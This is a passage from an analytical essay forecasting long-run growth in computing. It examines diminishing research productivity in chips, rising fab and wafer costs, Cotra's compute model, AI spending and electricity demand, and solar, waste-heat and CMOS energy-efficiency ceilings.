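Economists describe the link between research and progress with an idea production function. In its simplest form, *A* is the level of a technology, *S* is the amount of research effort and *α* is research productivity, the growth that each unit of effort buys:

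growth rate of *A* = *αS*

If *α* is constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially forever, and twice as many researchers would double the growth rate.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version 2020) tested this assumption on several technologies, including computer chips. The paper assumed that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years since 1971, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. To estimate the effective number of researchers, it added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of college-educated men. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten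 years.

The estimated fall in research productivity depends on which research one counts. Bloom and colleagues found an 8-fold fall when they weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, and a 26-fold fall on a broader measure. Because researchers may duplicate each other's work, twice as many of them may find fewer than twice as many ideas. A fairly strong allowance for this reduced the estimated decline from 6.8% to 5.1% a year.

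To model falling productivity, they made it depend on how far the technology has already come:

growth rate of *A* = *αA*^(−*β*)*S*

The exponent *β* measures how quickly returns diminish. For growth to stay constant, *A*^*β* has to rise as fast as *S*, so *A* grows at the growth rate of *S* divided by *β*. For chips, *A* grew 35% a year while research effort grew about 7% a year, so *β* is 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, it is more than 3. Returns to chip research therefore diminish unusually slowly, but research productivity fell quickly because companies expanded research so much.

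### If research stops outgrowing the economy

Another century of 35% growth would require about 1,100 times as much research effort. If one worker in 10,000 now does this research and the workforce stays the same size, about one in nine would have to do it by the end.

If research spending can grow only as fast as the world economy, it can pay for more researchers only if there are more workers, because wages tend to rise with output per worker. World population is growing by less than 1% a year, and demographers expect it to peak this century.

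The second equation can be solved for effort that grows at a steady rate *n*, starting from a growth rate of *g*₀:

*A*(*t*)/*A*(0) = [1 + *βg*₀(e^(*nt*) − 1)/*n*]^(1/*β*)

The table uses a *β* of 0.2 and a starting growth rate of 35%. All rates are continuous.

| Growth in research effort, per year | Increase in density over 100 years | Density growth in year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (past rate) | 2×10¹⁵ | 35% |
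| 3% | 2×10⁸ | 15% |
| 1% | 4×10⁵ | 7% |
| 0% | 3×10⁴ | 4% |

If research effort stays constant, the growth rate halves after 14 years and keeps falling. Density rises by 4.5 orders of magnitude in a century, almost 11 fewer than if effort keeps growing at its past rate. The rise is 5.6 orders of magnitude with the narrow measure of research and 4.3 with the broad one.

These figures rely on a relationship that nobody has observed with a flat research budget. Density and effort both rose over time from 1971 to 2014, so the data can't show whether productivity fell because chips became denser or for some other reason. The starting rate may also be too high. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) puts the recent doubling time of transistor density at more than three years, or growth of at most 23% a year. Starting from 23%, constant effort gives 3.7 orders of magnitude.

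### Rock's law and the cost of a factory

Manufacturing has also become more expensive. Moore described a second law, which he credited to Intel board member Arthur Rock, that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. Conversable Economist (2025) puts the cost of an advanced factory at more than $10 billion and reports that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC typically spends 30% to 50% of its revenue on factories and equipment.

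Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive, but a modest slowdown in density growth can remove most of the savings. Suppose the cost of a new factory doubles every four years, but each factory processes the same number of wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. If transistor density doubles every two years, a factory built four years later costs twice as much but makes four times as many transistors, so the capital cost of each one halves, a fall of 16% a year. If density doubles every three years, the fall is only 6% a year, and if it doubles every four years, the cost doesn't fall at all.

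Recent estimates of factory costs vary, partly because factories differ in size. ICLE, a law and economics research center, estimates $10 billion to $20 billion. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, gives $20 billion to $25 billion for the Terafab, a factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin 2026) compares factories of equal capacity. Equipping one to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for TSMC's N5 manufacturing generation and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for the newer N2 and A16. The cost rose partly because manufacturers can now reuse much less of their equipment than the 60% to 70% they could reuse at the last major transition.

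One objection to century-long forecasts of computing is that, on present trends, a chip factory would cost more than the whole world produces by about 2080. This is correct if Rock's law holds, meaning that the cost of a factory doubles every four years. Starting from $25 billion in 2026, the cost would overtake world output, now about $125 trillion, in 2075 if output stayed constant, or in 2085 if it grew 3% a year. The cost would become a problem much earlier, since even with 3% growth a factory would cost 1% of world output in about 2053.

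But Rock's law has not held recently. A leading factory cost about $14 billion in 2015, and doubling every four years would have brought that to $94 billion by 2026, at least three times the actual figure. TSMC started mass production of N5 in 2020 and N2 in late 2025, so Bajarin's estimates imply a doubling time of a little over six years. If costs kept doubling at that rate and world output grew 3% a year, a factory wouldn't cost more than world output until after 2130.

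The objection still shows that chip makers can't shrink transistors indefinitely by building ever larger factories. At some point the next generation won't be worth its cost. Chip makers could then keep making the last affordable generation in factories they have already paid for. Rock's law is therefore a reason to expect transistors to stop shrinking, but it doesn't limit how many chips people can make.

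Chip makers have to decide whether new lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers with light, are worth their price. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its newest type, High NA EUV, collects light from a wider range of angles and so prints finer details. These machines cost up to $400 million each, according to 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026). TSMC held back from using them because it didn't think the productivity gain justified the price. It now plans to use them for mass production from 2030, two years after Samsung. By September 2026, four customers were running a total of ten machines, and Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption now depends mainly on whether chip makers can justify the cost.

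### Density gains without price gains

The price of a finished wafer has risen with every recent generation. SemiMedia gives about $2,000 for the 90-nanometer generation in 2004, $10,000 for 7-nanometer, $16,000 for 5-nanometer and nearly $20,000 for 3-nanometer wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives $25,000 to $27,000 for 3-nanometer wafers and about $30,000 for 2-nanometer wafers. The price of a leading wafer therefore rose about 15-fold from 2004 to 2025, or 14% a year.

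For decades, the cost of a transistor fell by about 30% with each generation of chips because more transistors fit on each wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Milind Shah of Google found that this decline stopped with the 28-nanometer generation in 2012 and that the cost has been flat since. If the decline had continued through the seven generations from 20-nanometer to 2-nanometer, a transistor would now cost about a twelfth as much as in 2012. Shah's result agreed with a 2014 analysis by Zvi Or-Bach, whose company promoted three-dimensional chips and so had an interest in showing that shrinking transistors no longer made them cheaper.

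Bajarin estimates that the cost per transistor has started to rise. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make with N5 and about $11 with A16. He considers a cost from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars plausible for A16, and he is more confident that the cost is rising than he is about its exact level.

Nobody outside the manufacturers can check these numbers properly. Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM made this complaint about earlier charts showing rising costs. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, reported that he traced all of them to one consultancy's model, and that Intel said its own costs were still on track but kept its wafer costs secret. Bajarin's model is proprietary too. Separate analyses agree that transistors stopped getting much cheaper, so the evidence for that is fairly good, but there is weaker evidence that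 their cost has doubled since N5.

Wafer prices are easier to observe than costs, but they include profit, and AI demand has made advanced wafers scarce. TSMC raised the price of some 3-nanometer wafers by up to 15% in 2026, according to 董's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that another increase may follow in early 2027. Building more factories could reverse price rises caused by scarcity, but not those caused by additional manufacturing steps.

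Demand also explains why companies keep paying the rising costs. Bajarin argues that without AI, these costs would have sharply slowed the newest generations of chips, because few other customers earn enough from a chip to cover them. Instead, the chip industry is reaching $1 trillion in annual sales in 2026, four years ahead of schedule. *How chips got to $1T* (Hutcheson, 2026) attributes this to a shift from selling chips on cost to selling them on value. TSMC's capital spending is $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and 董 cites a forecast of $90 billion for 2028. That growth of almost 30% a year can't continue for many decades in a world economy growing at 3%.

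### The roadmap into the 2030s

Chip makers have announced new chip generations and manufacturing tools for most of the next decade. A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. As the channel gets shorter, the gate has less control over it and current leaks. Manufacturers responded first with FinFETs, in which the gate covers three sides of a raised fin, and more recently with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds a stack of thin sheets.

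- **2026:** A16 adds backside power delivery, which moves the power wires to the underside of the wafer and leaves more room above for signals. SemiMedia reports that it is 8% to 10% faster than N2P, an improved version of N2, or uses 15% to 20% less power, and has 10% higher density.
- **2028:** TSMC plans mass production of A14, with a second generation of gate-all-around transistors, according to PhoneArena.
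- **2031 to 2033:** TSMC and ASML aim to have a test line for 12-inch photomasks by 2031 and to use them in production by 2033. A photomask carries the pattern that the machine prints, and the industry now uses 6-inch ones. ASML expects the larger size to let High NA machines process 40% more wafers.

Intel and Samsung also support the larger masks, but only TSMC set a schedule (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). Many researchers expect the next transistor structure to be the complementary FET, which stacks the two types of transistor that logic circuits need.

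At the planned gain of 10% a generation, density would take seven generations to double, which used to take one. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* repeats a rumor that an A16-class wafer will cost 50% more than an N2 wafer. If it held 10% more transistors, each would cost about 36% more. A buyer might still choose A16 for its lower power use, especially where electricity is scarce.

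Stacking and packaging are other ways to put more transistors in a device. AI chips already sit beside stacks of memory in one package, and manufacturers can join several processor chips in the same way. This saves space and shortens the distance data has to travel, but manufacturers still have to make every layer, and defects accumulate as layers are added. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of working after assembly, only about 89% of the finished stacks work. Stacking can therefore greatly increase the number of transistors per package without making each transistor cheaper.

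### Progress without cheaper transistors

The price of AI computing has still kept falling. If transistors have cost the same since 2012, hardly any of the 37-fold improvement from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 came from cheaper transistors. Most of it must have come from using transistors better, for example by devoting more of the chip to the multiplications that AI needs. Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity only for transistor counts, so their result could be right about transistors but too pessimistic about computing.

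*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reports that chips built for a single purpose made simulations of biological molecules 100 times as fast and video decoding 500 times as efficient. But such chips are expensive to design, often can't run new algorithms, and make sense only where the market is large enough, as it now easily is for AI.

Chips could also improve by using shorter numbers. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 8 bits to 1 would shrink it about 64-fold. If chips could get this gain and another 500-fold from specialization, the total would be about 4.5 orders of magnitude, compared with the roughly 17 needed to extend the price trend to 2122. Even 4.5 is a generous estimate, since AI chips are already highly specialized and many calculations need more than one bit.

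Companies can also move their research to whatever currently gives the best returns. Huawei, which can't buy EUV machines, has focused on combining different chips in one package and on a design approach it calls LogicFolding. Hutcheson, quoted by Lapedus, thinks Western companies neglected this kind of work because EUV let them go back to shrinking transistors. If so, some fairly cheap improvements may still be available.

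The history of the wider economy gives less reason for optimism about switching fields. Inventors could always leave an exhausted technology for a newer one, and the US economy since the 1930s includes the results of those moves. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 23-fold over that period while research productivity fell 41-fold. New fields kept growth going, but it still required more and more research. Nintil mentions a later study that found the same pattern outside the United States.

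Under the idea production function, one obvious way to offset diminishing returns is for AI systems to do the research. Research effort could then grow much faster than the number of human workers.

### Slower growth and a true ceiling

Diminishing returns of this kind make growth slower and slower, but never produce a ceiling by themselves. Zhang reaches a similar conclusion by fitting a curve to past data, in which the logarithm of transistor density grows in proportion to *t*/ln *t*, where *t* is the number of years since 1943. Growth slows very gradually on this curve. If density doubled every three years in 2022, it would rise by 9.3 orders of magnitude by 2122, compared with 10 if the doubling time never changed. The curve seems too gentle to match the slowdown Zhang describes, in which the doubling time rises from two years to three. That is a one-third fall in the growth rate, but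 the curve's growth rate falls by only about 14% between 1975 and 2022.

Engineers have often mistaken ordinary obstacles for limits that no amount of effort could overcome. Markov gives the example of the rule that light can't form a spot much smaller than its wavelength. This seemed to prevent lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometers from printing 65-nanometer features, but manufacturers distorted the masks to compensate for the blur and used the lasers for several smaller generations. Forecasters have also been too optimistic. The industry's roadmap once predicted 10 GHz processors for the 45-nanometer generation, which in practice ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

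The spacing of atoms is a much firmer limit. Markov puts the maximum at about one device per nanometer, even for radically new kinds of device. In a flat layer, that allows 10¹² devices per square millimeter, compared with roughly 3×10⁸ for the densest logic chips today, so only about 3.5 orders of magnitude remain. Density would reach the limit in 23 years if it grew 35% a year, in 35 years if it doubled every three years, and in 58 years under the idea production function with constant research effort. The increases of 4.5 orders of magnitude or more in the table are therefore impossible in a single flat layer. Achieving them by 2122 would require manufacturers to stack layers and find a way to make each added layer cheaply.

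## Spending, electricity and materials as carrying capacities

Better chips add to the supply of computing only if someone can pay for them, power them and get the parts to build them. Spending, electricity and materials each set a carrying capacity. Some rough estimates of these capacities allow less than a tenfold increase, while the largest allows more than a trillionfold increase.

### Cotra's model

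In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built two such ceilings into a forecast. She wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Half of her model estimates how many FLOP the training would take. The other half estimates how many FLOP a developer could afford in each year from 2025 to 2100:

1. In 2025 a dollar buys 4×10¹⁷ FLOP. The price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years, so price-performance grows 1.32x a year, until it levels off at 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.
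2. The most expensive training run of 2025 costs $1 billion, in 2020 dollars. Spending doubles every two years until it levels off at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.
3. That economy grows 3% a year, so the cap on spending rises at the same rate.
4. Spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar gives the training compute a developer can afford.

*Transformative AI and Compute* explains that price-performance, spending and improvements in algorithms each follow a logistic curve. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given result by at most one to five orders of magnitude, but they don't add any FLOP, so the figures below exclude them.

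Cotra based the spending cap on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which each cost around 0.5% of US GDP for four years. She thought AI would be more valuable economically and strategically, so she allowed up to 1% of GDP for up to five years. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* objects that this assumes a clear incentive to build a transformative model, which would make the cap an upper bound rather than a median.

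The price cap has weaker support. It allows about six orders of magnitude of progress, half as many as computing gained between the 1960s and the 2020s. Cotra could identify the sources of only the first 144-fold improvement, over about 20 years. She expected a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chip designs suited to AI, and 8 from making mature designs more cheaply and spreading their development costs over more years of sales. She said this was probably the least informed part of the model.

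### When the caps would bind

If price-performance grew exponentially all the way to its cap, it would get there in 2078. The logistic curve reaches half the cap in that year and 90% of it in 2086. The equivalent dates for spending are about 2042 and 2049, if the largest economy produced $24 trillion in 2025 (again in 2020 dollars). Treating each cap as a sharp corner gives three phases:

| Period | What still grows | Growth in training compute, per year | Training compute at the end |
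|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2042 | Price-performance, GDP and the share of GDP | 1.87x | 2×10³¹ FLOP |
| 2042–2078 | Price-performance and GDP | 1.36x | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| 2078–2122 | GDP | 1.03x | 4×10³⁶ FLOP |

Cotra's model stops in 2100, so the end of the last row is an extension. The caps strongly determine the result in that row, where training compute grows less in the final 44 years than in the first three.

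The dates depend heavily on the inputs. The XPT superforecasters' median answers implied that prices would halve every 4.1 years, and that spending would start at $35 million and double every 8.4 years. With those inputs and Cotra's starting price, the price cap would bind in 2112 and the spending cap would not bind until the late 22nd century.

So far, Cotra's inputs have produced much better forecasts than the superforecasters'. With her inputs, the model gives 7×10²⁶ FLOP for 2026, close to the nearly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train GPT-6 Astra. The forecast is close because two errors nearly cancel. At the price estimated from the New Carlisle data center, GPT-6 Astra cost about $500 million to train, roughly a third of what the model gives, but each dollar bought about four times as many FLOP as forecast.

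Both dates would be earlier if recent growth rates continued. If training costs kept rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, a single run would cost 1% of US GDP in about 2032, a decade earlier than in Cotra's model. If price-performance kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year from its present level, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar in about 2065.

### AI spending as a share of GDP

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds up the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total was about $97 billion in 2020, had passed $400 billion by 2025 and is expected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. The totals for 2025 and 2026 equal about 1.3% and 2.5% of US GDP, but the companies also build outside the US, and not everything they buy is for AI.

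*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) measures business spending within the United States on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings. This spending was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The difference of 1.2 percentage points is a reasonable rough estimate of what AI has added, and it is more than twice Apollo's share of GDP. Worldwide, TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, or about 0.8% of world output. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives the firm's forecast for the following year.

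Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American AI buildout will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecoms booms. So 1% of GDP is clearly too low a limit on what a country will spend on AI computing.

However, 1% of GDP could easily be too high a limit for one training run. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) shows that final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai bought for research and development. Developers also need computing to serve their customers. Suppose a final run takes a quarter of a developer's research computing, and research takes half of all its computing. If the run cost 1% of GDP, the developer would spend 8% of GDP on computing. A government project with no customers could spend less.

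The share can't keep rising for long. TrendForce's forecasts imply that the nine companies' spending will grow 106% in 2026 and about 60% in 2027. If it kept growing 60% a year while the world economy grew 3%, it would reach a quarter of world output in about 2034, which is roughly the share the whole world now invests in everything, including housing and roads.

Lenders may stop the increase much earlier. In 2026 the five American companies' capital spending is set to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they rely increasingly on leases, joint ventures and private credit. The International Energy Agency (IEA) warns in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the pace of construction now depends on market sentiment. Such a financial limit is hard to predict and could disappear within a few years.

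### Growth after the share stops rising

The equation for training compute can be split once more:

training compute = share of GDP spent on the run × GDP × FLOP per dollar

The growth rate of training compute is the sum of the growth rates of price-performance, GDP and the share of GDP spent on training. Once that share stops rising, only price-performance and GDP contribute. If price-performance grows 1.4x a year and GDP grows 3%, training compute would then grow 1.44x a year instead of 5x. That is 0.16 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.70, so an increase that now takes one year would take more than four.

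Even 1.44x may be too fast, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. If sales grow only as fast as the economy, research spending probably will too, and diminishing returns would then slow improvements in price-performance. In Cotra's model, prices keep halving every 2.5 years for decades after spending has levelled off. Treating spending and price-performance as independent is probably the model's most optimistic feature.

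Falling profit margins would help a little. If profit made up as much as 60% of the price of a training system, eliminating it would make computing 2.5 times cheaper. But this could happen only once, and it would equal less than three years of progress at 1.4x a year.

### Electricity now and in 2030

A data center that draws one gigawatt (GW) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. The world's data centers together used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts this at 1.5% of world electricity. Data centers built mainly for AI used about 155 TWh, or 0.5%. Because electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, AI's share of all energy was 0.1% to 0.2%.

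These estimates are fairly uncertain. The Energy Institute and S&P Global put data centers' electricity use at about 788 TWh in 2025, a higher figure partly because it includes cryptocurrency mining. Epoch AI calculates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, or 263 TWh over a full year. Some of the gap between 263 TWh and 155 TWh must come from chips that arrived late in the year or sat idle.

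The IEA projects that all data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity, and that AI data centers will triple their use. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports roughly 1,000 TWh from the agency's November outlook. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. The IEA expects shortages of equipment and grid connections to slow construction.

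Extending recent trends gives much higher estimates of electricity demand. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centers in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030. Running continuously, they would use 876 TWh a year, nearly twice the IEA's projection for AI data centers worldwide. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates 183 GW for the United States by 2032.

None of these forecasts is large compared with the world's electricity supply. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that total consumption will rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027, more than four times what the agency expects data centers to add in the five years to 2030. The difficulty is local, in places such as Ireland, where data centers already use more than 20% of the electricity, and Virginia, where they use more than a quarter.

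Electricity is also cheap compared with the equipment it powers. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $700 million a year. Developers can therefore afford to pay well above the usual price to get power quickly. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

At present prices, spending would limit the growth of computing before electricity did. About two-thirds of the cost of a campus is computing equipment. If that lasts five years and the rest lasts twenty, replacing them costs about $6 billion a year for each gigawatt. Spending 1% of world output a year would support about 200 GW, which would use less than 6% of the electricity the world now generates. To use 30% of it, AI companies would have to spend more than 5% of world output every year. Electricity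 becomes the tighter limit only if a gigawatt's worth of equipment gets much cheaper, which could well happen over a century.

### Sunlight as a ceiling

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much energy AI could eventually use. It starts from AI chips using 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, a share that might grow 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. Solar power on Earth might also increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply AI's energy use by about 300,000, or roughly five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output from space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

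AI has since used some of that room for growth. It now uses 0.5% of world electricity, so its share can grow only 20- to 60-fold before it reaches 10% to 30%.

The 3,000-fold increase in supply is a distant upper limit. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) compares world energy production of 633 exajoules a year with the sunlight that reaches Earth, which is about 8,600 times as much. A 3,000-fold increase would therefore require turning more than a third of that sunlight into useful energy. The ground receives an average of about 180 watts per square meter, counting nights and clouds, and good solar panels convert about a quarter of it. Even if such panels covered the whole planet, oceans included, they would supply only about 1,100 times present energy use. Panels on 5% of the land would supply about 17 times present energy use, or about 90 times the electricity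 the world now generates.

Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate how long growing demand would take to reach an energy ceiling. If demand grows at a continuous rate *r*, the time is *k*/*r*, where *k* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to present demand. If the ceiling is all the sunlight reaching Earth, *k* is about 9. World energy demand would reach that level in about 300 years at 3% a year, or in about 60 years at 15%, which is roughly how fast data center demand has grown recently.

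The 60-year figure comes from applying the growth rate of a small sector to the whole world's energy use. If only data centers' electricity use grew 15% a year from its present 485 TWh, in about 100 years they would need as much energy as all the sunlight reaching Earth. That is close to 2122, but the calculation is more a reason to expect slower growth than a forecast.

The speed of construction matters too. Making solar panels takes energy, and *The AI industrial explosion* points out that an economy powered by panels can't grow faster than the panels can generate the energy used to make them. In good locations, panels already do this in less than a year. If it takes one year, and a tenth of their output goes to making more panels, solar capacity can grow about 10% a year, ignoring wear. A 3,000-fold expansion would take 84 years at that rate.

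### Waste heat

Nuclear fusion wouldn't remove the limit on energy use on Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, contains enough energy for about 25 billion years at the present rate of use. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and fusion would add heat that the Earth doesn't otherwise receive.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the effect by balancing the heat the planet absorbs against the heat it radiates into space. For small amounts of waste heat, the result is:

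Δ*T*/*T*₀ ≈ *Q*/[(1 − *A*)*S*]

Here *T*₀ is the Earth's average surface temperature in kelvins (about 288), Δ*T* is the warming, and *Q* is the waste heat in watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. *S* is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square meter), and *A* is the fraction the planet reflects (0.3). Each watt per square meter of waste heat therefore warms the Earth by about 0.3°C. Balbi and Lingam tested their model on industrial regions and got 0.36°C, compared with 0.44°C to 0.54°C in detailed climate simulations. The true effect is therefore probably a little larger.

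Waste heat now amounts to 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse effect of human emissions. If energy use grew 3% a year until 2122, waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.2°C. At 100 times present use, it would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. At 3,000 times, the full version of the equation gives a warming of about 31°C, which would make most of the planet uninhabitable.

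Solar power adds less heat, because the panels mostly absorb sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The extra heat comes from sunlight that the Earth would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam's formula puts it at about 22% of the energy collected if panels are perfectly efficient and reflect 10% of sunlight. If panels turn a quarter of the light into electricity, the extra heat is about 90% of the electricity they produce. A power station that boils water releases two to three times its electrical output as heat, so solar still adds much less. Panels over dark ocean water would add hardly any heat.

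The table shows how much more electricity AI could use than in 2025 if it took 30% of the supply under each limit. The third row leaves out heat lost in power stations.

| Limit on total supply | AI's electricity compared with 2025 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Present electricity generation | 60 times | 1.8 |
| Solar panels on 5% of land | 6,000 times | 3.8 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 1°C | 30,000 times | 4.5 |
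| 3,000 times present energy use | 1 million times | 6.0 |
| The Sun's whole output | 6×10¹⁵ times | 15.8 |

The last two figures are higher than Forethought's, mainly because Forethought treats AI's share of electricity as if it were its share of all energy. Present solar panels can't reach the fourth row, and reaching it with fusion would overheat the planet. Four to five orders of magnitude is therefore a more realistic ceiling than six for a civilization that stays on Earth. To go much further, people would have to move the computers into space as well as the solar panels, because energy sent back to Earth would end up as heat here.

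### The memory shortage of 2026

The IEA wrote in its 2026 report on AI that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside AI chips, had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. Tight supply has already led companies further up the supply chain to invest more, according to Klein, but new factories take years to build.

Meanwhile, AI developers have had to pay more for computing. Hourly GPU rental prices rose 30% in early 2026, although a chip normally rents for less as it ages and better ones appear. Renters got fewer FLOP per dollar, even as the computing power of the world's AI chips kept growing about 2.6x a year.

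The supply and price of computing can rise together when spending grows faster than production. If buyers double their spending on AI hardware in a year but factories can deliver only 1.8 times as much computing, buyers get 80% more computing at an average price 11% higher. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that more AI servers will ship in 2027 and that more expensive components will raise the average price per rack. The price per FLOP may not rise, however, because a rack may contain more computing than the year before.

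A rough calculation suggests that new computing was still getting cheaper in 2026, but more slowly. The nine cloud companies' capital spending grew 2.06x, while the computing power of AI chips sold had been growing about 2.5x a year. Dividing the second figure by the first gives price-performance growth of 1.2x, compared with 1.49x a year from 2023 to 2025. The comparison is loose because capital spending also covers buildings and equipment for later years. Still, forecasters would probably underestimate the long-run trend in price-performance if they measured it only during a shortage, and overestimate it if they measured it only during a glut.

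### Which ceilings move

If AI already takes half of all the memory that factories can make, taking a larger share could at most double its supply. After that, AI's memory supply could grow only as fast as total memory production. AI would also soon run out of room to grow by taking a larger share of other resources. If its electricity use kept growing 50% a year and the world's total grew 3%, AI would reach 30% of the total in about 11 years.

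Much of the recent growth in computing has come from taking larger shares of existing resources. This is faster than expanding those resources. A memory maker, for example, can switch a production line to AI much sooner than it can build a factory. Once the shares stop rising, the growth of AI computing depends on how fast the economy, the power supply and the chip industry grow, and on how much computing engineers can get from each dollar and each unit of electricity.

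A bottleneck is usually temporary if high prices lead someone to build more. For instance, orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA thinks investment in energy equipment and chip factories could push data centers' electricity use above its central projection after 2030. Ostrovsky attributes the decades without growth in American power generation to flat demand, and expects supply to grow now that demand is rising.

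Temporary bottlenecks have little effect on a forecast for 2122. If a quantity grows 1.5x a year and a shortage stops its growth for two years, its value in 2122 would be lower by a factor of 2.25, or about a third of an order of magnitude. Six such interruptions would lower it by about two orders of magnitude. A permanent fall in growth from 1.5x to 1.4x a year would lower it by almost three orders of magnitude.

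A limit without a physical cause can also last a long time. Communities increasingly oppose data centers because of noise, pollution or electricity prices, and higher chip prices don't reduce this opposition. If enough governments refused permission to build, the supply of computing could level off many orders of magnitude below what sunlight could power. Nobody has a good way to estimate that ceiling, and an election could raise or lower it.

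The price cap in Cotra's model also depends on electricity. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 72 million joules. To get 10²⁴ FLOP from that, a computer would have to do about 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule, even if the chips were free. Forethought puts the best present figure at about 10¹³. Unless electricity becomes far cheaper, reaching Cotra's cap would therefore require computers more than a thousand times as energy-efficient as today's best.

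## Physical limits on computing

Cotra's price cap would require computers to do about 1.4×10¹⁶ FLOP per joule. Whether physics allows this depends on the technology assumed. The nearest limit applies to today's type of transistor. More distant limits apply to any machine that erases information, to any machine at all, and finally to everything a civilization could ever compute.

### The limit for present-day transistors

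Nearly all chips use CMOS, a type of circuit in which transistors represent ones and zeros as high and low voltages. A CMOS chip produces most of its heat when it switches a transistor or charges a wire. For Epoch AI, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the least energy these two steps could take:

energy per FLOP = *N* × (*Q* + *CV*²)

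Here *N* is the number of transistors that switch in each FLOP, *Q* is the heat from each switch, *C* is the capacitance of the wire that each switch charges (the charge the wire holds per volt), and *V* is the voltage. The table gives the range for each in a chip optimized as far as possible.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 30 to 3,000 | Gate counts for a 4-bit multiplier, plus overhead |
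| *Q* | 3×10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier studies of how little energy a reliable switch needs |
| *C* | 2.5×10⁻¹⁹ to 4×10⁻¹⁷ farads | Wires 12.5 to 190 nanometers long, with a capacitance per meter between a tenth of today's value and today's value |
| *V* | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Studies of low-voltage circuits and the industry's roadmap |

The lowest value of *N* is based on the assumptions that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and that a tenth of them switch in each multiplication. Real chips have a lot of overhead. Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

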